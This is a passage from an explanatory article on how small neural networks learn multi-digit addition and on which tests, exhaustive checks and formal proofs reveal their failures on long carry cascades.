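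Rare cascades probably don't explain these errors. In binary, half of all columns are passing columns, so a carry crosses all 12 columns in about one in 8,192 pairs of numbers. The training set would contain about 1,400 such pairs. Most of the errors involved the correct sum or a change to one of its three highest digits, but Back de Luca and Fountoulakis did not sort them by carry pattern.

The faulty models rarely made the same errors. At ten digits, no two of the ten faulty models failed on the same held-out example, so ten well-chosen examples would be enough to detect them all. A tester choosing examples at random would need 3,010,601 of them, or 95.7% of the set, for a 95% chance of detecting every faulty model. The sample must be this large mainly because one model made only one error.

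A majority vote among any three of the ten-digit models would have been right on every held-out example because their errors don't overlap. A vote cannot remove a weakness that all the models share, such as the Neural GPU's failure on long carries.

### Which tests catch which faults

The next table shows how four possible faults in a ten-digit adder with forward output would affect its results on four tests. The four-digit sums in the last column have leading zeros to fit the model's format.

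| Fault | 10,000 random sums, 99% needed | A million random sums, no errors allowed | One sum for each carry pattern | Every sum of two four-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookahead depth of 3 | missed | caught | caught | caught |
| Lookahead depth of 8 | missed | missed 99% of the time | caught | missed |
| Wrong whenever the first number is 1234567890 | missed | almost always missed | almost always missed | missed |
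| Wrong only on numbers with more than ten digits | missed | missed | missed | missed |

Exhaustive testing shows whether a model is correct on every input it covers, and for small tasks it can find faults that a random test misses. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) examines small transformers trained so that researchers could convert them into readable Python code. One had to count how often each value appeared in a list, and scored 100% on a random test. A program that searches for counterexamples then found that it failed on a list of seven 4s.

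The researchers ran a second model of the same size on all 335,922 possible lists of up to seven values. It failed on 42, each containing a value that appeared six or seven times. After they added more lists with high counts to the training data, five retrained models answered every list correctly.

Testing every possible sum quickly becomes impractical as the numbers get longer. There are 100 million sums of two four-digit numbers, 10 billion for five digits and 10^20 for ten digits. Testing all the four-digit sums covers cascades only up to length 3, so a model with a lookahead depth of 4 would pass even though its algorithm is incomplete.

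Testing every carry pattern catches any model that looks only a fixed number of columns ahead, but it can miss errors that depend on particular digits. If there is evidence that the model sorts its columns into the three types, such errors are less likely but still possible.

Circuit analysis can also show a tester where to look, as it did with the two-column rule. But the search by Quirke and colleagues missed heads that mattered only as a group. It could also miss a head that reacts to one particular number, because disabling that head would not change the answers to ordinary questions.

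### Proofs about a trained network

A circuit can also be the starting point for a mathematical proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Running a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the models.

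The models attend most to the largest number and copy it. Gross and colleagues used this fact to check far fewer cases. Their proof took about four million times less computation and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. Reducing the computation by another factor of 16 lowered the guarantee to 70.2%. The guarantee weakens because the researchers must assume the worst possible behavior from every part of the network they leave unexplained, and these allowances add up.

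Proofs of average accuracy can miss the same cases as random tests. An adder proven right on 99.9999% of uniformly drawn sums could still fail on every full-length cascade. Gross and colleagues note that their proof method also works for other distributions of inputs, so a researcher could try to prove a separate guarantee for each cascade length.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to build such a proof from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal values into simpler features. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) points out that these proof methods still work only on small models.

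*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) made a proof possible by restricting the network's input to one column at a time. A language model with 0.8 billion parameters takes an image of the column and outputs the answer digit and the carry. An ordinary program writes them down and moves to the next column. Each operand cell is blank or holds one of ten digits, and the carry has two possible values, so addition has only 11 × 11 × 2 = 242 different inputs.

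Mohsenvand proved that if the model is right on every view, it is right on sums of any length. The model was right on all 242 views, and on 2,204 more for other kinds of arithmetic. The check took 3.5 minutes on a laptop.

The guarantee depends on the program that moves from column to column, which Mohsenvand did not formally verify, and on how the computer runs the model. When Mohsenvand compressed an earlier version to four bits per weight, some answers that had been safely right became clearly wrong. The program also writes each carry on the sheet, so the model never has to work out a whole cascade by itself.

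Mohsenvand also compared Sketchpad with other models on 220 problems, including sums of up to 1,000 digits. Sketchpad solved all 220, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217. If both had the same error rate, GPT-6.1 Sol would make all three errors about one time in eight, so the scores alone are weak evidence that Sketchpad is more reliable. The check of every view is much stronger evidence.

This kind of guarantee is impossible for models in general if each step can also read all the earlier ones. Mohsenvand proved that, for any finite set of tests, some model of this kind passes them all but fails on a longer problem. In the example, an attention head adds a disturbance that grows with the length of the text. The disturbance is too weak to change any test answer but eventually becomes strong enough to change the answer to a longer problem.

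The same problem affects reversed output. The correct rule uses only two digits from the new column and three from the one before, which gives 100 × 200 = 20,000 possible cases. If a model's output depended only on those five digits, testing every case would show whether it can add numbers of any length. But an ordinary attention head gives some weight to every earlier digit, so a model could pass all 20,000 cases and still fail on a longer sum.

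### What a failure says about the algorithm

Price and colleagues concluded from the failures on long carries that the Neural GPU had not fully learned the "true algorithm", by which they meant a procedure that gives the right answer for every input, including kinds that rarely occur in training.

One objection is that a network of fixed size cannot meet this standard, because its numbers have limited precision and it usually has a fixed number of layers. It may therefore add exactly only up to a certain length. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke wrote an addition program for their type of transformer that needs n + 2 layers for n-digit numbers. They don't claim this is the minimum, and other designs can find a carry with only two layers. Still, it is reasonable not to expect a small model to add 1,000-digit numbers.

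This does not explain the Neural GPU's failures, because most of its decimal models would fail on the longest cascades even in ten-digit sums.

A network with fixed weights can sometimes handle inputs of any length. In *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026), Mohsenvand trained small networks to answer questions such as whether one person is another's ancestor. The networks repeat the same layer as often as needed and pass on only yes-or-no values, so small errors cannot build up. They trained on at most 16 family statements. All 23 that learned the task passed a finite check proving that they are right for any number of statements, if a language model reads each statement correctly and nobody is their own ancestor. A suitable design may therefore allow similar guarantees for addition.

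Others point to models that succeed on cascades they never saw in training. The best examples are the models that trained on their own answers and wrote the digits in reverse order. Their success is good evidence of a general carry rule, but only for sums of up to 20 digits. The best Neural GPU model would also have passed a 20-digit test, yet its limit was 112 carries.

A program can give a wrong answer even when its underlying rule is complete. The counting program that failed on seven 4s counted them correctly but answered six, because no training example had required a seven and so seven was not among its possible outputs. A program can also add two-digit numbers correctly without a carry rule, by looking up each answer in a table of all 10,000 sums.

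The pattern of errors across cascade lengths and digits is more informative than a single right or wrong answer. A claim that a model has learned addition should state the range of numbers it covers.

### Cascades in everyday sums

How much an incomplete rule matters in practice depends on which sums people ask for, which uniform sampling represents poorly. A model with a lookahead depth of 3 fails on 0.045% of sums when it adds uniformly drawn four-digit numbers. Suppose instead that 1% of the questions are pairs that total exactly 10,000, such as 3742 + 6258. The model gets about 90% of those wrong, so its overall failure rate rises to about 0.94%, 21 times higher.

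Prices can have a similar effect, because many end in 99. In 19.99 + 0.01 = 20.00, for example, the carry passes through two columns. Other common sums have fewer long cascades than random ones. When a counter goes up by one, a carry passes through three or more columns once in 10,000 steps, compared with about 32 times in 10,000 random ten-digit sums. Sums of small numbers have few columns for a carry to pass through.

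A developer could estimate the model's failure rate in real use by testing it separately on each cascade length, then weighting the results by how often each length occurs in a record of users' sums. This estimate would not apply if someone deliberately chose sums that the model gets wrong.
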